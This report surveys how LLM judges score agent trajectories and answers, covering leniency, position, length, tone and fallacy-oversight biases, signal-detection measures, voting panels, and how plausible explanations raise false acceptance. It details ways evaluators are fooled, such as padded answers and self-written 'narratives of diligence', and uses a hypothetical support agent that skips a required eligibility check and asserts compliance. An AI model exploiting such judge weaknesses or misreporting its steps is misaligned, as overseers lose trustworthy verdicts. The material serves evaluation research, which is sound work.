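# Holistic and positive biases of LLM judges in evaluating reasoning processes and agent trajectories

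## How a language model judges an agent's work

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or approves the work of another system. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the practice broadly as using such models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions against predefined rules, criteria or preferences. Developers adopted it because human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which measures how much wording a translation shares with a reference text, are fast but poorly suited to open-ended work. A language model can follow written grading instructions quickly. According to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), developers now rely on judges' verdicts to compare models and to supply rewards in training, so a judge's errors can affect how the next model behaves as well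 as distort the evaluation of the current one.

LLM judges at first mostly graded single answers, but much of the work they grade now comes from agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. The judge reads a record of the agent's run, called a trajectory, and much of that record is the agent's own account of what it was doing. Several studies suggest that judges pass faulty runs when the record looks plausible. How strong that evidence is depends on what the record contains, what the judge was asked, and which errors each study counted.

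### What a trajectory contains

Suppose a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund a kettle. The shop's procedure requires an eligibility check before any payment. The run goes as follows.

| Step | Stated reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the order details. | Look up the order | Kettle, 40 euros, delivered nine days ago |
| 2 | I should read the returns policy. | Fetch the policy | Full refund if the eligibility check passes |
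| 3 | The order qualifies. | Refund 40 euros | Refund issued |

The agent then tells the customer that 40 euros are on their way. The amount is right and the order was eligible, but the agent never ran the eligibility check. The case is modelled on *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a study that simulates a support desk whose payment tool, like a real payments interface, will refund an order that nobody has checked. Mohammadi calls a fault silent if the run still ends in the required refund or escalation, as this one does, and loud if it does not.

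*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, defines the same structure formally. A trajectory of $T$ steps is a sequence of triples $(r_t, c_t, s_t)$, where $r_t$ is the reasoning at step $t$, $c_t$ the tool call and $s_t$ the tool's response. This definition excludes the user's request and the final answer. Mohammadi includes both, and this broader definition is more convenient because a judge normally reads them together with the steps. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, each step pairs a screenshot with a thought and an action. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected such runs of up to 100 steps in *OSReward*.

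These parts differ as evidence because the observations come from the environment, while the agent writes the reasoning and the final reply. In step 3, no observation supports the agent's statement "The order qualifies". *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of account as a narrative of diligence rather than evidence, and notes that it may not faithfully record what the agent did.

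The record can also be incomplete. You et al. write the ordinary judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the item under evaluation, $C$ the supplied context (instructions, reference answers, examples) and $\hat{y}$ the verdict. The verdict can depend only on $x$, $C$ and what the model already knows. If the tool had reported a refund that never reached the shop's database, this judge could not detect the error. You et al. use the name "Agent-as-a-Judge" only for evaluators that carry out explicit checks before they decide, for instance by querying the database.

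### Choices in setting up a judge

Outcome evaluation covers whether the agent reached the right result, and process evaluation covers whether it got there properly. The kettle refund passes on outcome but fails on process because the agent skipped the eligibility check. "Outcome" can mean either the state of the world after the run or only the reply to the user. Some benchmarks use a program to compare the final state with the required one, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such checks use privileges that a deployed system may lack. A judge that reads only the request and the reply has much less evidence. If the agent had run the eligibility check, its reply could have been word for word the same. The judge would then accept both runs equally often, and a more capable model would be no better at telling them apart.

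A judge's input and its instructions can be set separately. For example, a judge may see every step the agent took but be told to grade only the reply. Mohammadi's reply-only and step-checking judges differ in both input and instructions, so the study includes a further test that varies each separately.

In whole-trajectory judging, the model returns one verdict or score for the complete run. In a typical prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge receives the instruction and the trajectory, with directions to look for errors and illogical steps, and must end with TRUE or FALSE on whether the run completed the task. The judge may not see the whole run, however. The judges that Sun and colleagues tested received the text of the agent's reasoning and actions but, by default, only the last five screenshots.

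In step-by-step judging, the judge gives a verdict on each step or passage. In *Counsel* (2026), the judge sees what the agent saw at a given step and the agent's output there, but not later steps or its own earlier verdicts. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), at every step the judge must identify which subgoals the agent is pursuing, and decide whether each is feasible at that point and whether the agent makes progress on it or completes it. Whether a judge can catch an omission depends heavily on how much of the earlier record it sees with each step. Step 3 of the kettle refund looks fine on its own, and the fault appears only when the judge looks back and finds no eligibility check.

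Judges also differ in the form of their answer. A pointwise judge considers one item and returns a score, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, or a yes or no. A pairwise judge chooses the better of two items, which *BabelJudge* (2026) describes as the standard approach for agent trajectories. Gu and colleagues cite work in which language models agreed with people more closely on pairwise choices than on scores. But a pairwise choice is only relative, so if both agents skipped the eligibility check, the judge may still name a winner unless the format allows an answer such as "both bad". Pairwise choices also hide a judge's general tendency to accept work, because a judge that would pass both runs on their own can still pick the better one.

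Finally, the judge may work with a rubric, a written list of criteria. A line such as "Did the agent confirm eligibility before it paid?" would direct the judge to the silent fault, but only if the rubric's writer had thought to include it. The judge can answer all the criteria in one pass or take them separately. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran both arrangements in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and treated separate answers as primary, because research on human raters since the 1920s has documented halo effects, in which a general impression of a person or a piece of work influences the marks for particular qualities.

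### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that passes or fails work can err by passing faulty work (false acceptance) or failing sound work (false rejection). Suppose Agents A and B each produce 100 trajectories, and 40 of A's and 60 of B's are sound. The same judge grades both agents, accepting 95% of sound trajectories and 40% of faulty ones.

| Trajectories | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
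|---|---|---|
| Agent A, 40 sound | 38 | 2 |
| Agent A, 60 faulty | 24 | 36 |
| Agent B, 60 sound | 57 | 3 |
| Agent B, 40 faulty | 16 | 24 |

The judge marks 62% of Agent A's trajectories as successful, but the true rate is 40%. Its verdicts are correct on 74 of the 100 trajectories (38 successes and 36 failures), compared with 60 for a judge that rejected everything. For Agent B, it marks 73% as successful, and the true rate is 60%. The judge therefore ranks the two agents correctly but shows a gap of 11 points instead of 20.

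The general relation appears in Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*. Write $g$ for the true share of sound work, $H$ for the judge's acceptance rate on sound work and $F$ for its acceptance rate on faulty work. The expected reported success rate is then

$$P = gH + (1-g)F.$$

It follows that a true difference between two agents shrinks by the factor $H - F$, here 0.55, so long as $H$ and $F$ are the same for both. (With good estimates of $H$ and $F$ one can also solve the equation for $g$ and recover the true rate.)

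*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes two meanings of "false acceptance rate". The first is the probability that a trajectory is faulty and the judge accepts it, which is 24% for Agent A and 16% for Agent B. The second is the probability that the judge accepts a trajectory given that it is faulty, which is 40% for both agents. The first rate is lower for Agent B only because Agent B produces fewer faulty trajectories, so the second is the better measure of the judge.

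Studies define "positive" differently, so a high false-positive rate can mean that a judge is much too lenient or much too harsh. Jain and colleagues treat valid work as the positive case, so a false positive in their study is faulty work that the judge accepted. Mohammadi treats a flagged fault as the positive case, so a false positive is a sound run that the judge faulted. Chen and colleagues also count rejection as the positive response; their "hit" is a rejected error and their "false alarm" is a rejected correct answer. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses "acceptance" and "rejection" for all rates from here on, whatever the original study called them.

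### Leniency and discrimination

Leniency is a tendency to accept when the evidence does not decide. Discrimination is how differently a judge treats sound and faulty work, whatever its leniency. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, gives a way to measure the two separately. It supposes that each trajectory leaves the judge with some amount of evidence that the work is sound. Sound trajectories tend to leave more of it than faulty ones, but the two distributions overlap. The judge accepts whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to their midpoint. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, gives the standard estimators:

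$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with 50% at zero. For the judge above, $z(0.95)$ is about 1.64 and $z(0.40)$ about −0.25, which gives $d' \approx 1.90$ and $c \approx -0.70$. Here, a negative $c$ means the judge is lenient. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the response of interest, so in their paper $d'$ is the same but a negative $c$ means the judge is inclined to reject.

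Some invented judges show how the two measures come apart.

| Judge | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Reported success, Agents A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge above | 95% | 40% | 1.90 | −0.70 | 62% and 73% |
| Same discrimination, neutral threshold | 83% | 17% | 1.90 | 0 | 43% and 57% |
| Weak discrimination, neutral threshold | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 48% and 52% |
| No discrimination | 62% | 62% | 0 | −0.31 | 62% and 62% |

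Moving the original judge's threshold to neutral brings the rate it reports for Agent A within about three points of the true rate and raises its agreement from 74% to 83%, but it does not improve the judge's ability to tell good work from bad. The judge also wrongly rejects 17% of sound work instead of 5%. A stricter threshold would not help the judge in the last row, which would reject more of everything and still report the same rate for both agents.

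This is why Chen and colleagues say that the two problems have opposite remedies, recalibration for a misplaced threshold and a more capable model for poor discrimination. But a more capable model will not help if the judge cannot discriminate because the fault never appears in what it reads, as with the judge that saw only the reply about the kettle refund. That judge needs a different view of the run. A threshold can also be hard to move in the desired direction. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers to questions about videos, worked examples weighted towards acceptance made the judge more lenient, but examples weighted just as heavily towards rejection did not make it stricter than the human consensus.

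The estimators also assume that the evidence from sound and faulty work is equally spread, and *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative measure for cases where it is not. They fail when a judge accepts all or none of a sample, because $z$ is then infinite, so Chen and colleagues apply a standard correction for extreme rates. Finally, $d'$ depends on both the judge and the set of faults, and almost any judge will appear to discriminate well when the errors are glaring.

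### Two claims about these judges

One claim in the literature is that LLM judges lean towards acceptance, which means that $c$ is negative. The other is that an overall impression hides local faults, so a model asked for one verdict on a long run misses errors it would catch if it examined the steps. The second claim is mainly about discrimination. If it is true, $d'$ should be higher when the same model judges the same trajectories step by step.

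Both would show up as false acceptance, so they are easy to confuse. The first and third judges in the last table both accept 40% of faulty work, yet only one is lenient. Readers can't distinguish the two problems if a study reports how many faults a judge missed but not how it treated sound work. Judges may also be biased toward rejection, since some of those that Chen and colleagues tested rejected a great deal of correct work.

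The names for these effects vary between papers. Jain and colleagues write of "positive bias" and "agreeableness bias", and Sun and colleagues of "leniency bias". *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) borrows "severity" from research on human raters for the opposite end of the same scale. The meaning of "holistic" is even less settled. *Time to REFLECT* uses it for a judgment on a full trajectory or report, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch use it for reading a whole rubric at once, although their judge still returns a separate verdict on each criterion. "Holistic bias" and "positive bias" are therefore best treated as descriptive labels rather than technical terms, and two papers that use the same label may have measured different things.

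## Position, length and leniency biases in judging single answers

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published one of the first systematic studies of LLM judges, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions on subjects from role-play to mathematics, and tested whether a language model could replace people in comparing chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But they also found that features that should not matter could often change a verdict.

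### Order and length

To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice, getting two similar responses each time. They then had a judge compare the two responses in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured whichever came first | Favoured whichever came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
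| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56.2% when the experimenters renamed the assistants, so part of its preference was for the label "Assistant A" rather than for the first position. The test was hard because both answers came from the same model and even people could not always tell them apart. The figures therefore show how a judge behaves when it has little basis for preferring either answer.

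The "repetitive list" attack tests whether a judge prefers a longer answer that adds no information. GPT-4 rephrased the items in 23 answers that contained a numbered list, and the rephrased items were put in front of the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 91.3% of the answers (21 of 23) and GPT-4 on 8.7% (2 of 23).

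The paper's remedy for position bias is still the obvious one and doesn't require retraining the judge. The evaluator presents each pair of answers in both orders and records a win only if the same answer wins twice, or randomises the order so that the bias averages out over many comparisons. Zheng and colleagues also raised GPT-4's consistency from 65.0% to 77.5% by adding worked examples to the prompt, but warned that a consistent judge may not be accurate.

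A smaller experiment in the same paper is more directly relevant to false acceptance. GPT-4 graded two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 cases, it called an incorrect answer correct. It made this mistake even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately, apparently because the answers it was grading misled it. Having GPT-4 reason step by step before its verdict reduced the failures to 6 of 20, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3.

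Judges have improved since then. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, repeated the order and padding tests in July 2026 on LLMBar, an adversarial set of 419 answer pairs. They compared Qwen3 models of four sizes with four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Swapping the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, but only 11.7% to 14.7% from the MiniMax models. A fixed, innocuous string of padding produced a length bias of 54.7% in the smallest model and roughly 13% in the MiniMax family. Across the eight judges, accuracy and the rate of position flips were almost perfectly correlated ($r = -0.957$), although that rests on one dataset and only eight models. A newer release was no guarantee of a steadier judge, since the latest, M2.7, was at the top of its family's range. (MiniMax was the stronger of the two families, but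 GLM-5.1, which the study used as a reference judge, had the best accuracy on LLMBar, 90.0%.)

Some of these flips are chance, since a judge may change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) measured how often this happens and subtracted it from the flip rate. It re-ran most of the tests in CALM, a benchmark of twelve judge biases from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). After the subtraction, swapping the answers changed 37 of 100 verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 from GPT-4o, but at most 6 from any of five judges released in 2026. Without the subtraction, those five flipped on between 4% and 15% of pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% when the prompt stayed the same.

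Length bias has reversed direction, and the 2026 judges now penalize padding. Padding the worse answer changed 16 of 100 verdicts from GPT-3.5 Turbo beyond chance, and no more than 3 from the 2026 judges. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer instead, the 2026 judges changed 10 to 19 verdicts in 100. CALM had padded only the worse answer, so its test could not distinguish judges that penalize padding from judges that ignore length. Penalizing redundant text can be reasonable, but the prompt told every judge to ignore length.

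Tone still has a large effect. Rewriting an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful changed 29 to 38 of 100 verdicts from the 2026 judges, almost always when the better answer was the one rewritten. The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not account for all of these changes. Still, these judges plainly react to presentation, and the near-disappearance of position bias does not mean the other biases have gone too. Position bias can also come back. The study mainly tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. All eight showed position bias, including two built on Qwen3.8-27B, one of the 2026 judges that did not meet the study's threshold for it.

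### Right result, wrong reasoning

Unlike biases involving order, length or tone, fallacy oversight concerns the substance of an answer. Ye and colleagues define it as a judge's tendency to ignore logical errors in the reasoning steps and consider only whether the final result is correct. Suppose two answers both conclude that 3.8 is greater than 3.11, one because 0.8 is greater than 0.11 and the other because 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge that rates them equally has overlooked the fallacy. Among the single-answer tests, this one is closest to the silent fault in the kettle refund example.

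The CALM test uses 500 questions in school mathematics, competition mathematics and science. For each question, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two answers that both reached the right result, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the better answer to make its logic chaotic while keeping its conclusion. The other answer was now better, so a judge that had rejected it before the rewrite should now prefer it.

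Ye and colleagues report scores between 91.7% and 98.5% for six LLM judges from 2024. The scores appear under a heading that elsewhere means "verdict unchanged", but the procedure in their appendix counts a changed verdict as correct. If the scores follow that procedure, the judges overlooked the broken reasoning in only 1.5% to 8.3% of cases. The re-test two years later gave similar figures for most judges.

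| Judge | Broken reasoning overlooked, per 100 beyond chance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 31 to 40 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 4 to 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 3 to 7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 2 to 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 1 to 4 |

Lukassen and colleagues report a bias only if the whole interval lies above 5, as it does for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is hard to reconcile with the original. CALM, which calls the model ChatGPT, scored it at 91.7%, but in the re-test it reacted correctly to the same rewrites only 62% of the time. The re-test used a lower sampling temperature and shuffled the order of the answers, but neither change seems enough to explain a gap of 30 points.

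The measure is also slightly unfair to the judges, because it can count a correct verdict as an oversight. This happens when a judge preferred the weaker answer from the start and still preferred it after the other answer's reasoning was broken. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the better of the two unaltered answers about 94% of the time, so it picked the weaker one about 6% of the time. It left about 8% of its verdicts unchanged, so as many as 6 of every 8 unchanged verdicts could be correct.

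A more serious limitation is that the faults are glaring. GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to make the reasoning as convoluted and incorrect as possible. In one sample, the solution to a problem about the price of a pen invokes a parallel universe, unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale before reaching the correct answer of one dollar. The judge also had a sensible answer to compare it with. It is somewhat reassuring that most judges noticed the faults, but this is almost no evidence about whether they would notice one bad step in a plausible argument.

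Subtler biases may be harder for models to recognise. Ye and colleagues also prompted models to identify which bias was present in a judging task. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3.5 identified fallacy oversight in 52% and 46% of cases, respectively, but recognised a claim that most people prefer one answer in 100% and 92%.

### A model of leniency

None of the tests so far measures leniency, which doesn't show up in pairwise choices. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) studied judges that answer only "correct" or "incorrect", using a task that left as little room for opinion as possible. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge compared the answers with a list of reference answers. Human graders agreed with their own majority 98.5% of the time, so a judge that differed from them was probably wrong.

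Their model of leniency has two parameters. With probability $P_c$ the judge applies the criteria and reaches the correct verdict. Otherwise it says "correct" with probability $P_+$, whatever the answer. A right answer can therefore pass in two ways, and a wrong one can fail in two ways:

$$\text{right answers accepted} = P_c + (1-P_c)P_+$$

$$\text{wrong answers rejected} = P_c + (1-P_c)(1-P_+).$$

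In the notation used earlier, the first line is $H$ and the second is $1 - F$, so $P_c = H - F$ and $P_+ = F/(1-P_c)$. $P_c$ is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the true difference between two agents. It therefore measures discrimination, while $P_+$ measures leniency, with 0.5 as neutral. Unlike signal detection theory, the model treats evidence as all or nothing.

The next table lists the values that Thakur and colleagues estimated for eight judges. The last two columns show the results of applying the formulas above to those values.

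| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% |
| Llama2-70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 100% | 34% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.74 | 0.87 | 97% | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 96% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.82 | 98% | 10% |
| Llama3-70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |

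Seven of the eight judges lean towards "correct" when they fail to apply the criteria. The better judges accept fewer wrong answers mainly because they apply the criteria more often. Llama3-70B has a higher $P_+$ than Mistral-7B but accepts less than half as many wrong answers.

JudgeLM-7B, a model fine-tuned for judging, is the exception. Its $P_+$ of 0.19 means that it usually outputs "incorrect" when it fails to apply the criteria, and the formulas imply that it rejects about a quarter of right answers. It agreed with the human graders about as closely as Mistral-7B did (0.65 and 0.66 on Scott's $\pi$, which corrects for chance), but these scores don't show that the two models make opposite mistakes.

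Thakur and colleagues also counted errors and found that the judges that agreed best with people made more false rejections than false acceptances. This need not contradict a $P_+$ above 0.5, because the number of false rejections depends on how many right answers there were to reject. With GPT-4's values, false rejections outnumber false acceptances once 69% of the answers are right. With Llama3-70B's values the figure is 90%, so the two results are harder to reconcile for that model. It seems clear that the weaker judges mostly erred by accepting wrong answers.

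GPT-4 caught 98.3% of answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs with "Edward" where the answer required "Edward VI". Llama3-70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. Judges may miss agents' faults for the same reason, since these are often omissions. Some judges, notably Llama2-70B, also passed a significant number of dummy answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure". Thakur and colleagues guess that with nothing relevant to evaluate, the judge may have graded one of the reference answers instead.

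Leniency does less harm when judges are used only to rank models. A program that checked only whether the reply contained a reference answer ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did (a rank correlation of 0.99), about as well as GPT-4, although it agreed with people far less on individual answers.

### The agreeableness study

GPT-4 accepted roughly a tenth of wrong answers when it had a reference answer, but judges without one can do far worse. Jain and colleagues had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs that school students had written for 69 assignments. The same 14 models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 pieces of feedback from six of the models and found 453 invalid because they gave incorrect advice or referred to code that did not exist.

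Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5-Pro had the highest rejection rate for invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate for valid feedback, at 83.8%.

Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. The reported success rates also made the judges look more reliable than they were. By Jain and colleagues' equation, given earlier, a judge with $H = 0.96$ and $F = 0.75$ would report 94.4% for a model whose true rate is 92.5%, an error of about two points. For a model that is right half the time, the same judge would report 85.5%. Agents on difficult tasks often have success rates closer to the second model's.

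The largest single error in the study, however, was an underestimate. Estimates for Qwen Coder Plus ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%, and the true figure was 92.8%, so the harshest judge was 17.6 percentage points too low. Jain and colleagues describe a general tendency to overestimate, which held on average, but a poor choice of judge could produce an underestimate instead.

The prompt may have contributed to the leniency. It warned that feedback might be invalid, but it also attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant, which lends it some authority, and its worked example prints only one line of feedback in full, which is valid. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* found that worked examples can make a judge more lenient, so repeating the experiment with an example that ended in a rejection would have been useful.

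Under Thakur's model, the headline figures imply little discrimination. If a judge accepts 96% of valid items and rejects 25% of invalid ones, then $P_c = 0.96 + 0.25 - 1 = 0.21$ and $P_+ = 0.75/0.79$, or about 0.95. It applies the criteria in about a fifth of cases and nearly always labels the item valid in the rest. This is only an illustration, because the two figures are bounds and not one judge's measured rates. Gemini 2.5-Pro has a $P_c$ of 0.37 and a $P_+$ of 0.74, so under Thakur's model it tells good feedback from bad considerably better and is also less lenient.

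Under signal detection theory, however, Gemini 2.5-Pro is stricter than the illustrative judge but no better at telling good feedback from bad. Their discrimination is nearly equal, with a $d'$ of about 1.08 for the illustrative judge and 1.07 for Gemini 2.5-Pro, but their criteria differ greatly, at −1.21 and −0.45. One pair of rates is not enough to determine which account is right. That would require making a single judge more or less strict and seeing how its two rates change together. The answer matters because a misplaced threshold and poor discrimination call for different remedies.

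Jain and colleagues tried two corrections. The first replaced an ordinary majority vote of the 14 judges with a minority veto, which rejects an item if at least four judges vote "invalid". This raised the share of invalid feedback that the panel rejected from 19.2% to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. The panel's largest error in estimating any model's success rate fell from 4.8 points to 2.8.

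The veto was also less affected by missing votes. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, mostly because the output did not match the required format or the feedback it referred to. Before the researchers repaired some of these, the majority vote's largest error was 14.8 points, because items without enough usable "valid" votes counted as invalid, while the veto's results barely changed. But the veto depends on a chosen threshold, here four, and finding the best value requires human labels. A panel that rejects 30.9% of invalid feedback also still accepts more than two thirds of it.

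The second correction adjusts the totals, not the individual verdicts. It applies the equation $P = gH + (1-g)F$ to each pairing of a judge with a model under evaluation, giving 196 observed acceptance rates. A regression then estimates 42 unknowns from these rates: 14 success rates, and an $H$ and an $F$ for each of the 14 judges. A high acceptance rate can result from good work or a lenient judge, and a regression on the acceptance rates alone tends to attribute it to good work. Without human labels, the method was off by 15.8 points. Jain and colleagues therefore added a penalty for departing from the known values on models with human labels, and gave the most weight to the judges' rates of rejecting invalid work.

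The regression matched the best voting rule with one labelled model, and its error fell to 1.2 points with five. Using five labelled models left only one to test on each time, so the 1.2 is an average of six single errors. It may not be quite comparable with the veto's 2.8, which is the largest error across six models. The method assumes that a judge's $H$ and $F$ stay the same whichever model it grades. If a new model makes subtler mistakes than the old ones, $F$ will rise and the correction will be too small. The method also cannot identify which pieces of feedback were wrong, so it suits a leaderboard better than a system that has to decide whether to act on a particular answer.

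### Why panels of judges help so little

Voting is attractive because independent errors cancel out. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time, and larger panels are more accurate. Voting has two problems when the judges are LLMs.

When each judge is more likely than not to accept faulty work, a majority vote strengthens that tendency. Suppose that 14 judges each independently reject 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote, which needs at least seven rejections to block an item, would catch only about 4% of the invalid feedback. A veto by any four judges would catch about 48%. A minority rule therefore suits lenient judges, at least where they seldom reject sound work.

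The judges' errors also aren't independent. If they were, 14 such judges would all miss the same invalid item less than 2% of the time. In the study by Jain and colleagues, all 14 missed the same 26% or so of the invalid feedback (the figure caption says about 29%). No voting rule can catch those items without rejecting work that every judge accepted. Shared errors also explain why the actual veto caught 30.9% rather than something closer to 48%.

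Yang and colleagues studied panels made up of repeated samples from one judge and measured $\rho$, the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same question. The votes are independent when $\rho$ is 0, and when it is 1 the judge is either always right or always wrong on a given question, so asking again doesn't help. On LLMBar, $\rho$ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax judges.

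To predict what a panel would achieve, they supposed that each question has its own probability $q$ of a correct verdict, and that $q$ varies between questions according to a beta distribution:

$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1.$$

Here $p$ is the judge's average accuracy. When $\rho$ is near one, $s$ is near zero and almost all questions have a $q$ close to 0 or 1. For the judge that is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three reaches 78.4% accuracy if $\rho$ is 0, but only 70.4% if $\rho$ is 0.7 and 70.0% if it is 0.95. Even the lower correlations in the MiniMax family therefore remove nearly all of the benefit of voting.

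The predictions matched the results. On LLMBar, the median error was 7.8 points when assuming independence and 0.8 points with the corrected model. Qwen3-1.7B scored 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a gain well within the statistical uncertainty of the one-vote score.

Repeated samples from one model can be expected to correlate highly, but Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models also fell short of what independent errors would predict. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that the prompts on which irrelevant cues changed the verdicts of the 2026 LLM judges were largely those on which the decision models also went wrong, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two groups. Some items seem to be hard for almost any model, so a second opinion from another model adds less than it appears to.

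Debate between judges produced larger changes. When Qwen3-1.7B exchanged rebuttals with a much stronger judge, the pair's final accuracy was about 30 points higher than in the first round. This gain should not be credited to argument, because the software counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for answer A, and some of the improvement may only reflect replies that became readable later. The size of that share is unknown because the software recorded verdicts without the text behind them. Two strong judges, which presumably had less to gain from either argument or readable replies, improved by at most 5 points.

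### From single answers to long records

These experiments show that LLM judges can be lenient, some of them severely so, but the results are a poor guide to how often a judge will pass a faulty trajectory. In each test, the judge read a short text that contained the error, whereas a trajectory may run to a hundred steps and its fault may be an action the agent never took. The tested answers also had no history of tool calls for the judge to compare with an agent's account of them.

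That last difference could help the judge as well as hurt it. When the system under evaluation writes all of the text, the judge can contradict it only from its own knowledge. A trajectory also contains observations from the environment, and a failed tool call is hard to dispute. A longer record can make a fault harder to find, but it also contains more evidence of the fault, and it is unclear in advance which will matter more. The rates for order and padding also don't apply to trajectories, so researchers have had to run separate versions of those tests.

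The single-answer tests also do not show whether an overall verdict hides local faults, because they did not compare one verdict on a long piece of work with separate verdicts on its parts. In the agreeableness study, however, the judges' leniency did not come from having to sum up a long piece of work in a single verdict. They gave a separate verdict, with a brief analysis, on every line of feedback and still accepted most of the invalid lines.

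## Experiments that change what accompanies the same work

The tests of padding and tone on single answers share a design that researchers have since applied to explanations, reviewers' opinions and earlier scores. The experimenter keeps the work fixed, changes one thing that accompanies it and compares the verdicts. The correct verdict stays the same, so any systematic change in the judge's verdicts must come from that one change. For example, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether judges treat equivalent programs alike when they differ only in variable names, comments or formatting.

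These experiments must account for random variation, because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the input is the same. They also need both sound and faulty work, because a cue that pushes a judge toward one answer will look helpful whenever that answer is right. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) had judges compare pairs of options in coding tasks and attached various cues to the first option. Some cues raised accuracy when the first option was correct and lowered it when the second was. On test-writing tasks, accuracy with the correct option first ranged from 25.4% to 88.1%, depending on the cue. An experiment that always put the correct option first could have made some of these cues look like improvements to the judge.

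### Plausible explanations

Agents usually explain what they are doing, and a judge normally reads the explanation along with the work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how an ordinary explanation affects the verdict on a single answer. The 14 judges were multimodal models, which read images as well as text. Each received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no reference answer, so it had to check the proposed answer against the image. It rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

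The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. It then wrote a justification of 80 to 100 words for every answer, right or wrong, under instructions to explain why this was the answer and not to invent visual details. In another condition, the judges saw the reasoning the model produced while answering. The table gives the average results for the 14 judges.

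| Text shown with the answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 76.7% |
| Justification written afterwards | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4% | 88.3% |

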